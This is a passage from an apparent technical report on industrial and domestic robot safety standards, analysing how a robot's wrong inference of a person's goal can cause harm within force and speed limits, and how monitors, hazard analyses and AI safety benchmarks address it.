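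v = F / √(μk)

The usual figures for the hand are an effective mass of 0.6 kg, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a force limit of 140 N for lasting pressure. For a brief knock the limit doubles to 280 N. The robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus everything it carries. Suppose the moving parts weigh 30 kg, the gripper 3 kg and the casting 12 kg. Then m_R is 15 + 15 = 30 kg, μ is 0.588 kg, and:

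v = 280 / √(0.588 × 75,000) ≈ 1.33 m/s

Without the 12 kg casting, m_R falls to 18 kg and the permitted speed rises by less than one per cent, to 1.34 m/s. This is correct physics for a free hand, which is so light that it bounces away from the robot in much the same way with or without the casting. An integrator can therefore learn almost nothing about how dangerous the casting is from the permitted speed for a knock to a free hand.

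The weight matters much more if the hand cannot move away. ISO distinguishes transient contact, in which the body part can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot can clamp it against something. If the casting comes down on a hand resting on a steel fixture, the whole 30 kg has to stop against the hand. The same energy argument, with m_R in place of μ and a force limit of 140 N, gives a maximum speed of 140 / √(30 × 75,000), or about 0.09 m/s, compared with 0.12 m/s without the casting. This is a rough estimate because it ignores the motors, which may keep pushing or reverse when they sense resistance. Even so, a speed that is acceptable for transient contact is more than ten times too fast for a trapped hand.

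The annex limits pressure as well as force, because 140 N through a sharp edge does far more damage than 140 N spread across a palm. An integrator could meet the force limit with a padded arm and still exceed the pressure limit with a rough casting. Other parts of the body have their own limits, so the integrator has to work out which parts the robot could reach. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition now requires a specific assessment of contact with the head and face.

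### What the limits do for the worker

When the model misreads the worker and the robot starts the next step too soon, how much the limits help depends on what the robot does in that step.

If a robot wrongly swings its arm away while a worker's hand is in the path, the contact limits help a great deal, because the arm bumps the hand at a speed that should at worst cause brief pain. The limits work equally well whether the cause is a wrong inference, a programming fault or a worker reaching out at a bad moment. This is the main strength of ISO 10218 as a protection against learned decision errors, and a considerable one, since many wrong decisions by an industrial robot end in a movement at the wrong time.

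If the arm lowers the casting towards the fixture while the worker's fingers are underneath, the limits still help only if the integrator foresaw that the fingers could be trapped. An integrator who assumed the hand would be free to move would have allowed a speed of over 1 m/s. Once the casting is resting on the fingers, its weight alone presses with 118 N, most of the 140 N limit.

In the original example, the robot opens its gripper. The arm may be standing perfectly still, and the casting falls.

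A 12 kg casting that falls one metre reaches the floor at about 4.4 m/s, and no controller can slow it as it falls. The contact limit for a brief knock to the hand allows the robot's arm to transfer about half a joule (F²/2k), while the casting lands with 118 joules, more than 200 times as much.

Separation monitoring could in principle prevent the injury, since a casting that falls when nobody is within 1.20 m will not hit anyone. But the worker has to come closer than that to fit the part. Usually the robot brings the casting, stops and lets the worker approach, so the danger starts when the worker arrives. A falling casting is arguably a "moving hazardous part" itself, because the 2016 specification includes the workpiece in its description of the shared space. The formula would then need a stopping distance for the casting, which the robot cannot stop once it has dropped it.

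A monitored standstill doesn't obviously help either. It checks that the robot stays still, but the gripper is often a separate device with its own valve, so it may open anyway. Hand-guided control comes closest to solving the problem, because the worker would move the casting into place, leaving the robot less to infer. But the worker must still tell the robot when to let go, and if the robot infers that moment from the worker's posture, it could let go at the wrong time.

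### What the integrator has to find

The 2016 ISO specification requires hazard identification to consider, at a minimum, certain hazards related to the robot, the robot system and the application. The hazards listed for the tool and the workpiece include "loss of workpiece", which covers the dropped casting. The integrator must also consider where the worker stands in relation to the parts, and the worker's possible reflexes, fatigue and mistakes. The integrator must consult the user and identify every reasonably foreseeable combination of task and hazard.

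Anyone who follows these instructions should notice that a casting could land on a foot, but they may overlook that the controller could cause it to fall. A weak grip, a burst air hose or a power cut comes to mind more naturally, and the standard encourages this focus. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2011 clause on tools dealt mainly with loss of energy and keeping hold of the load. An integrator might respond by choosing a gripper with a spring that holds it shut when the air supply fails. That is a good design, but it doesn't prevent a working gripper from opening on the controller's command.

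The 2025 edition gives the integrator more guidance on tools, with a longer clause, an advisory annex on their design and a separate table of their hazards. The list of tasks to consider has grown from 10 to 22 and now includes software integration and changes to the application, which would plausibly cover installing a new version of the model. Part 2 also has a binding annex of about 22 pages on the required performance of safety functions. The annex may include a function for releasing a load, but the free preview shows only the annex's title.

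If the integrator does identify the wrong inference as a cause, they then have to estimate how often it will happen. If the robot hands over 400 castings per shift and the model misjudges the moment once in 10,000 handovers, a casting will fall about once every 25 shifts, or every five weeks at one shift per working day. A factory would soon stop using a robot that dropped castings near someone's feet that often, even though its model was right 99.99% of the time.

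The integrator could add a load sensor that blocks the release until the gripper is carrying less than, say, 10 N of the casting's 118 N. If the sensor wrongly permitted one in 1,000 of the mistaken releases, a casting would fall once in 25,000 shifts, or roughly once a century with one shift per working day. That calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the sensor's, which is doubtful. When a worker briefly rests the casting on the edge of the fixture to get a better grip, this takes the weight off the sensor, and the model may also wrongly infer that the worker has finished. Both would then fail together, and the integrator would only discover this by watching how people do the job. A fixture that catches the casting, or a release button that the worker presses, avoids this problem, although a button gives up some of the convenience of goal inference.

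ISO 10218 allows any of these solutions and, judging by its freely available parts, prescribes none of them. One reason, Nelson Shea says in *ISO10218 Update Roberta Nelson Shea full interview*, published by the US automation trade association A3, is that Part 2 can't be very specific because welding, inspection, assembly and the many other uses of robots each have different risks. This is reasonable, since a rule about releasing castings would be useless to someone who integrates a paint sprayer. But a rule that the integrator must consider wrong decisions by the robot would be relevant to both uses, and ISO 13482 shows that a committee can write one.

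### Does the 2025 edition mention AI?

ISO 10218 probably has no requirement specific to AI. Neither part has a heading on artificial intelligence or machine learning, neither foreword lists them among the main changes, and none of the documents that Part 2 cites as requirements has either term in its title. Hartmann and colleagues, who worked from the full texts, describe new requirements on subjects from cybersecurity to instruction handbooks but report none on AI. Either term could still appear in a note or an example.

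People involved in the revision have said little about this in public. The clearest remark comes from Maren Roush, A3's standards manager for robotics, who worked closely with the committees. She told Mehta (2025), in *Updated Standard for Industrial Robots Covers Safety, Offers Clarification*, that the US version of the standard can also be used for AI-driven robots because it requires a risk assessment.

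Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 relies on ISO 12100:2010 for its risk assessment method. ISO 12100:2010 covers wrong inferences in principle, but it was written long before robots predicted what workers were about to do. An integrator with experience of learned models will consider wrong inferences, but one who has spent twenty years installing welding robots may overlook them.

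Roush doesn't say why the standard has no AI clause, and neither do Nelson Shea or the member from Analog Devices in their published accounts of the revision. The timetable may explain it. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), so it began when few factory robots used learned models to interpret people. By the final stages, the working group was trying to satisfy the reviewer who checks standards against EU machinery law. NSAI reports that the group wanted to do so with "minimal technical changes", and a new clause on learned decisions would have been a large change.

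## Does functional safety treat a wrong inference as a failure?

Functional safety mostly doesn't treat a wrong inference as a failure. ISO 13482 and ISO 10218 both use it to set how reliable safety functions, such as a protective stop or a speed limit, have to be. A kitchen robot that picks the wrong goal while every safety function works has not failed in this sense. Functional safety can help make a measure such as the barcode check dependable, but it doesn't show the maker that the robot needs one.

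ISO charges for its standards on performance levels and automated driving, so claims about their content are based on previews, trade guides and research papers. The main guidance on AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, is free to read in an Indian version that adopts it word for word.

### Failures by chance and failures by design

The Indian edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), repeats the core definitions from IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on safety-related systems working correctly. It belongs to the second step of the three-step method, technical protection.

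A safety function can fail because hardware wears out or breaks, which is called a random failure. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will stick, but the average failure rate across thousands of relays is fairly stable, so engineers can estimate it.

A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the design, the manufacturing or the instructions. If a programmer enters a speed limit in the wrong unit, every robot in the series has the wrong limit, and only a change to the design can fix it. Random failures were the main concern when safety functions used only hardware. As software took over these functions, attention moved to systematic failures.

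### From a possible injury to a failure rate

To find the performance level that a safety function needs under ISO 13849-1, from a (the weakest) to e, the designer answers three either-or questions:

- Would the injury be slight, or serious and usually permanent?
- Are people exposed to the hazard seldom and briefly, or often or for long?
- Could they avoid the harm under some conditions, or hardly ever?

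The mildest answers give level a. A serious injury adds two levels, and frequent exposure and a poor chance of escape add one each.

A casting dropped on the foot causes a serious injury, the worker stands near castings hundreds of times a shift, and hardly anyone could pull a foot away in time, so a load sensor that blocks an early release needs level e. A poisoning is also serious, but if the robot seldom handles chemicals, the barcode check needs only level c when the user can read the label and level d when the user can't.

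Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. Venus Automation's *Safety Guidelines* (2024), a trade guide, gives the boundaries from the 2016 European edition.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the worst permitted rate, running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
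| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

The engineer shows that a design reaches its level by combining its architecture (such as whether a second channel takes over if one fails) with two figures. One is the average time before a channel fails dangerously, rated high at 30 years or more. The other is the share of dangerous failures that self-tests detect, rated high at 99% or more.

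This arithmetic covers hardware. Engineers control systematic failures by writing a specification, building to it and testing against it. DGUV's *Änderung der DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide to the changes in the latest edition, explains that designers must specify the safety functions before they develop the parts that carry them out. If nobody specifies a safety function for the robot's goals, no performance level applies to those goals.

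### Why a wrong goal fits badly

Suppose the integrator did treat the factory robot's model as a safety function. In the earlier example, the robot made 50 handovers an hour (400 per eight-hour shift), and the model misjudged one in 10,000. That comes to 0.005 dangerous errors per hour, 50 times the limit for level a and 5,000 times the limit for level d. To reach level d, the model could misjudge no more than one handover in 50 million, and the integrator would need a vast amount of testing to demonstrate that rate.

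An hourly failure rate also describes a model's errors poorly, because the average hides how they are distributed. Relay failures are spread more or less evenly across a fleet of machines, whereas a model's mistakes tend to cluster around particular people and situations. One worker with an unusual way of shifting their weight might trigger the error every week while colleagues never see it.

A wrong goal might instead be a systematic failure. That category fits better because the same observations will usually produce the same mistake, and a design change, such as making the robot ask, would prevent it. But a failure means not doing what was required, and what the kitchen robot was required to do is as hard to define as a "wrong decision" in ISO 13482.

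TR 5469 recognises this difficulty. In machine learning, the choice of training data replaces a formal specification, so engineers have no individual statements to trace and test. They also can't easily test protective measures one at a time, as they can in ordinary software, where each measure is usually separate from the others. If the kitchen robot's maker adds training examples to make the robot more careful with cleaning fluid, the new data may also change how it handles medicine.

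Even the training data doesn't fully determine what the model will do. In *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2022) cited Cambridge work in which reordering the same data produced networks that behaved differently. Ladkin had argued a year earlier that TR 5469 rested on a misunderstanding.

### Harm without a fault

Car engineers met the same problem earlier, because a camera with no fault can still miss a pedestrian. Functional safety concentrates on components that malfunction, so *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) calls it "inward looking". Automated cars also need to be assessed for the limits of their sensors and the quality of their decisions.

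ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers functional insufficiencies in road vehicles, which are shortcomings of specification or performance that can cause harm without any fault. It leaves faults to another standard, ISO 26262. An insufficiency can cause harm only in certain circumstances. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on analysing such errors, describes a triggering condition as a combination of circumstances that makes a component produce a hazardously wrong output. For a car that misses a pedestrian, the condition might be bad weather together with unusual clothing.

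These terms describe the kitchen accident better than "failure" does.

| Term | In the kitchen |
|---|---|
| Insufficiency of specification | The maker never specified that the robot must ask when one of the likely goals involves a chemical |
| Performance insufficiency | The model can't distinguish a reach for the juice from a reach for the bottle beside it |
| Triggering condition | The meal has just ended and the two bottles stand close together |
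| Hazardous behaviour | The robot hands cleaning fluid to a thirsty person |

The person's missing glasses made the harm more likely after the robot's choice, but they are not part of the triggering condition because they didn't affect that choice.

A maker who borrowed the method would then sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), which applies ISO 21448 to a car's motion planner, describes the overall aim as reducing the number of known and unknown hazardous scenarios. The two bottles on the shelf become a known scenario once an engineer thinks of them. If a family keeps descaler in a water bottle, that scenario may remain unknown until someone drinks it.

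The contents list of ISO 21448 includes a clause on insufficiencies in planning algorithms, and its headings for possible remedies would also apply to the kitchen example. "System modification" could mean adding a microphone, "functional restrictions" could mean stopping the robot from fetching chemicals, and "handing over authority" could mean asking the user. The standard generally excludes hazards from toxicity, but it makes an exception where the intended functionality directly causes them, which would plausibly cover a robot whose job is to hand people bottles.

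The comparison with the car only partly holds. Engineers can check whether a pedestrian was there and look for the conditions that made the car's answer wrong. In the 74% example, identical observations can lead to either the right bottle or the wrong one, so analysing triggering conditions can show the maker when a reach is ambiguous, but not which guesses will be wrong.

ISO has since gone further for cars. According to ISO (2024), its specification on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, addresses "output insufficiencies" of AI elements alongside systematic errors and random hardware errors. It adapts the ordinary development process by giving the AI system its own safety requirements. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes this for a model that estimates battery charge. A robot maker could borrow from the specification voluntarily. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025)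 argue in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* that most of its technical content is useful well beyond cars.

### The guidance on AI outside cars

ISO/TR 22100-5, ISO's 2021 report on machine learning, covers AI only within set limits and not inside safety systems. In its example of a driverless factory vehicle, how people and the vehicle interact is "undetermined" within a set boundary, so protection depends on the sensors that detect bystanders. The report doesn't consider AI in those sensors.

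*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that ensuring safety only under defined conditions is inadequate, because the system itself must, by default, avoid operating outside them. For example, if a kitchen robot's maker excludes homes with small children from its intended use, the robot has to detect when a grandchild visits.

TR 5469 does consider AI inside safety systems, and it includes an example classification that sorts AI by how close it is to a safety function. The robot examples in the right-hand column are this report's illustrations, not ISO's.

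| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in a robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, able to make automated decisions | A learned person detector that triggers a protective stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without making such decisions | A learned diagnostic that looks for a failing sensor |
| B1 and B2 | A tool used only to develop the safety-related system, with automated decisions by the resulting function possible (B1) or not (B2) | A program that helps engineers write the stop logic |
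| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A planner whose mistakes make a load sensor intervene more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and behaviour control | A model that chooses how the robot greets people |

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards cover only some of the properties Class II technology needs, but additional methods can cover the rest. No adequate methods were known for Class III technology when the report came out. A neural network's underlying code libraries may be Class I, but the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

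At levels A1 to C, Class III technology therefore has no accepted route to sufficiently low risk. At level D, ordinary risk reduction is enough for any class, so a designer using a large neural network has a strong incentive to classify it as level D.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) does so for a model that helps operators understand hydrogen leaks. The emergency shutdown is independent and uses conventional logic, which supports the classification. But operators who trust a wrong prediction might let a leak grow until the shutdown has to act, which sounds more like the indirect effect of level C.

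The usage levels classify a model by its effect on safety functions, so a dangerous model can get an undemanding classification when nobody has built a safety function against the danger. If the kitchen robot's maker adds a barcode check, the goal model affects how often the check has to intervene, and ISO's example of level C is a technique that changes this demand rate. If the maker adds no check, the model has no such safety function to affect, and level D is easier to claim.

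### The successor to TR 5469

TR 5469 describes problems and possible solutions but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set them. BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems — Requirements*, an early proposal for the successor, states that existing general standards "do not comprehensively address requirements for AI safety-critical systems". It lists autonomous mobile robots as one example of where such systems are starting to appear.

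ISO and IEC dropped the plan for a single document in May 2024 and now have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for the first part, people should use that part with existing functional safety standards. Comments on a committee draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026. The hydrogen paper still described the specification as a committee draft in October.

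The content may therefore change. *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025) gives some idea of how. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, wants AI developers to adopt safety engineers' habits, including managing requirements, tracking versions and proving that the concept is valid. These habits would help with a carelessly trained model, but would help less in the 74% example, where the model's probabilities were already right.

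Reynolds & Moore's *ISO IEC TS 22440 inside the standard* (2026), a notice for a consultancy's webinar, lists "AI-based behavioral decision-making in robotics" among the developments the specification should enable. The specification's published scope is narrower, covering AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. So it will probably do more to govern how a maker builds a barcode check than to determine which robots need one.

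### A learned planner under a conventional monitor

In the usual design, the learned planner has no performance level. It proposes movements, and a separate monitor with simple code and its own reliable sensors compares the robot's speed, position or force with fixed limits. The planner can act while the values stay within the limits. When they approach a limit, the monitor takes over and usually stops the robot.

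For some hazards, engineers can prove that this works. Let d be the distance from the robot to a person, v the robot's speed towards them and a its braking deceleration. Leaving aside reaction time and the person's own movement, the robot can stop in time as long as this quantity is not negative:

h = d − v²/2a

The monitor does not restrict the planner while h is positive, and it brakes the robot when h reaches zero. During braking, d and v²/2a shrink at the same rate, so h stays at zero and the robot stops just short of the person. The factory robot in the earlier example must begin braking 0.10 m from the person. The proof requires no assumptions about the planner, so it holds even if the planner is a neural network or chooses actions at random.

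This is very attractive to manufacturers because they can update the planner without proving the monitor again, provided the update doesn't affect the monitor or its assumptions. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) similarly argues that a verifiable monitor in a car can meet the safety goals even when a complex AI component fails silently.

The argument for leaving the planner unrated has three premises:

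1. The monitor's limits cover every serious harm that the planner's choices could cause.
2. The monitor can measure whatever those limits refer to.
3. Stopping, or whatever else the monitor does, leaves people safe.

If all three are true, a working monitor prevents even the planner's worst decisions from causing serious harm, and only the monitor needs a performance level.

### Do the limits cover every serious harm?

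The limits can cover nearly all collision hazards. But IEC 61508 defines a safety function in respect of "a specific hazardous event", so a monitor protects only against events that someone has listed, and this approach depends on the list being complete. If the list includes the arm striking a person but not the robot handing someone poisonous cleaning fluid to drink, the monitor will work as designed and won't prevent the poisoning.

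A maker could try to cover everything by setting very strict limits. The kitchen robot, for example, might refuse to handle chemicals, knives, hot food and anything containing nuts. But TR 5469 warns that simple limits can inhibit a learned component so much that it merely mimics the limiter, which removes the reason for using a learned component.

### Can the monitor measure what matters?

Distance, speed, force and the weight on a gripper are easy to measure, but what a person wants is not. A monitor that assessed this independently would need its own goal inference, which would put a learned model inside the safety function, at usage level A1. TR 5469 accepts that technical supervision is sometimes not feasible, and gives highly complex decisions as an example.

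The techniques it describes for supervising learned models are also limited here. Some monitors detect inputs unlike the training data, but a person reaching for a shelf after dinner is an ordinary input. Other systems combine the outputs of several models by vote. In the 74% example, good models would all give roughly the same odds and select the cleaning fluid, even when that is the wrong item.

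A monitor could instead use the model's own confidence and make the robot ask whenever its best guess scores below 95%. This would have prevented the accident in the example. But even if the probabilities were perfectly accurate, up to one in 20 of the guesses that pass could be wrong, which is far too many to meet any performance level. Real classifiers also often assign high confidence to wrong guesses.

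Measuring something else that goes along with the danger works better. The barcode check identifies what is in the gripper, not what the person wants. This is enough for a product that nobody should drink, but peanuts are dangerous only to some guests, so the robot would also have to reliably identify the person in front of it.

### Is stopping safe?

Stopping a robot arm early enough is safe when it is about to hit someone, but when a robot is holding something up, safety depends on which function stops. TR 5469 gives switching off the power as an example of a fail-safe action. If a gripper needs power to hold a casting, though, switching it off would drop the casting and cause an injury. Similarly, a care robot that is helping someone out of a chair can't let go halfway.

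For systems that keep moving, the report adds the stricter condition that a safe state must still be reachable when the monitor intervenes. In the kitchen, the monitor therefore has to act before the handover.

A robot can ask the user instead of stopping, which makes the user the monitor. Human supervision can add its own risks. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from an automated car because they don't know about black ice on the road and don't understand why the car is being cautious. The user of a kitchen robot could likewise overrule a sensible refusal.

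### A deliberate boundary or a gap?

There are good reasons to leave the planner out of functional safety. Limits on motion apply to any technology, so the standards don't have to change whenever robot makers adopt a new kind of model. Assessors can also test these limits. Two laboratories that measure the same robot's stopping time should get nearly the same result, but nobody could promise that for a test of how well the robot understands people. A performance level for goal inference might even do harm if it were based on weak evidence, because buyers would trust it.

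Even if the planner is unrated, the maker must still carry out a risk assessment, and ISO 13482 specifically requires that assessment to cover wrong decisions. If it finds that a wrong goal could poison someone, the maker has to reduce that risk by some means. TR 5469 also recommends an architecture that tolerates failures over one that relies only on improving the AI. The earlier invented figures illustrate why, since the barcode check reduced poisonings far more than a better model did.

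This leaves too much to the risk assessment. For a protective stop, the designer gets three questions, a required level and a way to calculate whether the design reaches it. The designer must also consider wrong goals, but gets no method for deciding whether the robot needs a safety function to address them.

ISO 21448 shows that a committee can write a method for hazards that arise without a fault. Robots may need such a method less than cars do, because a slow arm can usually stop within centimetres, whereas a car on a motorway can't avoid danger just by stopping and so depends much more on good decisions. This is a fair reason to treat a robot's movements differently from a car's, but it doesn't apply to what the robot hands over. If a robot gives someone cleaning fluid to drink, moving slowly doesn't make the fluid less harmful.

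## Which harms from a misread goal stay within the force, speed and distance limits?

Most harms from a misread goal can happen while the robot stays within the force, speed and distance limits. The limits protect people from the robot's body, so they help when a misread goal ends in a bump or a squeeze. They do little when the robot hands over something dangerous, leaves the room in a dangerous state, fails to help, or helps the wrong person. Engineers can find many of these cases by analysis before an accident happens. Researchers have tested whether the AI models that control robots recognise physical danger, but hardly any of those tests require the robot to infer what someone wants.

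### Five kinds of harm

| Kind of harm | Example of a misread goal | What a force, speed or distance monitor registers |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the robot | The robot thinks a worker has finished and swings its arm away while a hand is in the path | A person too close or a force too high, so it can slow or stop the arm |
| Harm through an object | Someone reaches for a plate and the robot puts a hot pan in their hands | A slow, gentle handover |
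| A change left in the room | The robot thinks someone wants to cook, switches on the stove and leaves | Nothing unusual, and the robot may be elsewhere when the fire starts |
| Omission | The robot takes a person who has fallen for someone doing stretches and doesn't call for help | A robot standing still at a safe distance |
| Help for the wrong person, or help nobody wanted | A guest asks for a biscuit and the robot puts a peanut one on the plate of a child with an allergy | An ordinary movement |

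In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) divide measures against contact injuries into those that prevent a collision and those that limit its effects. ISO's separation distance is meant to prevent collisions, while its contact limits are meant to limit their effects.

A monitor can guard against some dangerous objects better than others. An engineer can treat a knife as part of the robot and keep the blade away from people while the arm carries it, but that protection ends at the handover. Heat and poison are harder to guard against because they don't change an object's shape. A temperature sensor can detect a hot pan and a barcode reader can identify a poison, but only if the robot has one. A heavy object such as the casting does its damage by falling after the robot has let go.

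A robot may change its surroundings in a way that hurts someone much later. In *Action Planning for Autonomous Systems with respect to Safety Aspects*, Ertle, Gamrad and colleagues give the examples of a domestic robot that puts an object on a hot cooking plate and an automatic parking system that leaves a car in a fire lane. The car does no harm until a fire engine needs to get past, and by then it may have been stationary for hours.

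Omissions matter most for robots that people rely on. In *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, Guiochet (2016) analysed MIRAS, a robotic walking aid for elderly care centres that also monitors the patient's health. Guiochet lists a patient falling with a late alarm or none as one of the hazards, and rates it as severe. A protective stop doesn't help in that case, and it could make things worse if it kept a robot from reaching the patient.

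MIRAS could also injure someone by giving unwanted help. It starts helping a patient stand up when it detects a force on its handles. A patient who grips the handles while bending down for a slipper might produce a similar force, and the robot would begin to lift. A force limit can't rule this out because it must allow enough force to lift a person.

Some unwanted help causes distress but no injury, so it falls outside ISO 12100's definition of harm. Researchers rarely measure this distress. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of robots that learn from human feedback, and only one measured how safe people felt.

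### Two early warnings

As early as 2010, Ertle, Voos and Söffker pointed out in *Development of Safe Autonomous Mobile Service Robots using an Active Integrated Approach* that a robot's "pure decisions", such as delivering a requested medicine, could be dangerous. They thought it nearly impossible to foresee every interaction at design time, so they wanted the robot to assess risks as it worked.

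Their method gives the robot general safety principles, for example that plastic near a heat source is hazardous. In its model, the risk is highest when the two touch and falls linearly to zero at 50 cm, so at 20 cm it is 60% of the maximum. This principle works even if the robot has misread why someone wants the bowl moved, because plastic on a hot stove is dangerous whatever they want. But whether it is safe to hand an adult cleaning fluid depends on whether they want to clean or to drink, so a principle to prevent the kitchen accident would either rely on the same uncertain inference about what the person wants or forbid every such handover.

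The companion paper on action planning adds a safety margin, measured in actions. If a robot can't reach a dangerous situation within its next *n* actions, it could choose those actions at random and still be safe. The kitchen robot in front of the open shelf can cause the accident in two actions, by picking up the bottle and handing it over. If the bottle were in a cupboard that only a person can open, the robot couldn't cause the accident unless someone opened it.

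The other warning came from Bristol Robotics Laboratory, which supported the UK's work on ISO 13482. In 2011 a team there analysed a design for a robot waiter, hoping to add to the standard's list of hazards. They applied guide words, fixed prompts such as "omission" or "early", to each of the robot's tasks. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) reports that the team found many internal errors this way, such as a gripper that doesn't hold the cup firmly, but that the prompts didn't lead them to ask what else might be in the room. The team concluded that a robot's "non-mission" interactions, those outside its intended job, might well outnumber the rest, and proposed surveying the environment for them first.

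They also warned that a list of guide words can look complete and mislead a manufacturer into thinking the assessment is complete too. Their own study excluded scalding from the start by assuming that no drink would be hot enough to need special handling. They also recorded an arm that fails to move as having no safety effect, which is true for a robot waiter but not for a robot fetching someone's inhaler.

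I'm not sure the survey would identify the kitchen accident. Taking bottles off a shelf is part of that robot's mission, so a team might list the cleaning fluid as something the robot could knock over without considering that the robot might serve it.

### One row of a HAZOP-UML table

Guiochet's method, HAZOP-UML, starts from HAZOP (hazard and operability study), which the chemical industry has used since the 1970s. In HAZOP, analysts combine a property of the process with a guide word, so "temperature" and "more" become "temperature too high", and then look for causes and consequences. A robot has no obvious list of such properties, so HAZOP-UML takes them from diagrams in UML, a standard notation for describing systems. The analyst writes down each use of the robot and the conditions that must hold before, during and after it, then applies six guide words to every condition.

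In one row for MIRAS, the condition is that the battery has enough charge to help the patient stand and sit down again. The guide word "no" means this condition is not met. The robot then starts lifting with too little charge, stops halfway and may let the patient fall. Guiochet recommends calculating the worst-case power consumption beforehand.

A row for the kitchen robot might look like this:

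| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use case | Hand an item to a person who has given no exact command |
| Condition | The person wants the item in the gripper |
| Guide word | Other than |
| Deviation | The robot treats the condition as true when it is false |
| Effect on the task | The robot hands over cleaning fluid instead of juice |
| Effect in the real world | Poisoning, if the person drinks before noticing |
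| Severity | Severe |
| Possible causes | An ambiguous reach, and a model that picks the more common goal |
| Recommendation | Block handovers of listed chemicals, or name the product and wait for an answer |
| Remarks | This can happen without any fault, and more training data of the same kind won't prevent it |

The same condition leads to other harms. The guide word "other than" also covers the reverse mistake, where the robot thinks a person doesn't want their medicine when they do. "Early" suggests a robot that worked out the goal correctly but too soon, before the person changed their mind. The guide words for messages between the robot and the people around it include "message sent to wrong object", which could lead an analyst to consider the biscuit on the wrong plate.

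This depends on someone writing "the person wants the item" as a condition. An engineer who built the robot to infer goals might instead write "the robot has identified the person's goal", and the robot's software would record that condition as met throughout the accident. The causes column could also mislead, since the MIRAS battery row lists only hardware or software failures and specification errors.

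The effort required is a weak reason to skip the analysis. Guiochet reports three robot projects in which analysts considered 993 to 2,520 deviations and identified 16 to 28 hazards. Each study took less than half a month of one person's work. Guiochet accepts that no single technique finds every hazard, and notes that the safety standards of the time, including ISO 13482, gave no specific guidance on which technique to use.

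### One unsafe control action in STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats safety as a problem of control. A controller acts on what it believes about the world, so a wrong belief can cause an accident even when every part works. This suits goal inference well. For each control action, the analyst considers what happens if the controller:

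- doesn't give it
- gives it in the wrong circumstances
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stops it too soon or continues it too long

In the kitchen, the loss to avoid is an injury, and the hazard is that someone holds a toxic product they take for a drink. The control action is opening the gripper. One unsafe control action is therefore: *the planner opens the gripper during a handover when the bottle contains a toxic product and the person expects a drink.*

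The corresponding safety constraint is that the planner must not release a toxic product to a person who expects a drink. But the planner can't observe what the person expects, so the analyst has to replace that condition with one the robot can check. For example, the robot must not release a listed product until the person has said the product's name. Saying yes wouldn't be enough.

The analyst then asks how the planner could still break the constraint. The bottle might have the wrong label, or the robot might hear the name in someone else's conversation. The analyst also asks what information could have corrected the planner's belief. In the original accident there was none, because the robot picked up and released the bottle without seeking any further sign of what the person wanted. This missing chance to correct the belief is harder to see from the HAZOP row, which records only the wrong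 belief.

### Models describe danger better than they avoid it

A robot with a general AI model might notice some hazards that no engineer listed. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report on Google DeepMind's robot models, calls this semantic safety. The term covers the countless common-sense constraints of working around people, not low-level functions such as collision avoidance.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test it with questions based on hospital injury reports. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version, and GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro both scored about 90% on its injury questions.

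*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which has 319 text scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 generated images. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 chose the most likely injury from four options with an average accuracy of 92.3%. The best score for judging how a proposed action would change the risk was only 74%, compared with 38% for always answering "no change". Only 41 of the 319 actions made an injury more likely, so even the best score is weak evidence that a model would recognise a dangerous action of its own.

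The models also did worse with pictures than with words. On video, the accuracy gap was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. The image test gave the models one of the robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load, and asked them to point to objects the robot could safely handle. The models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

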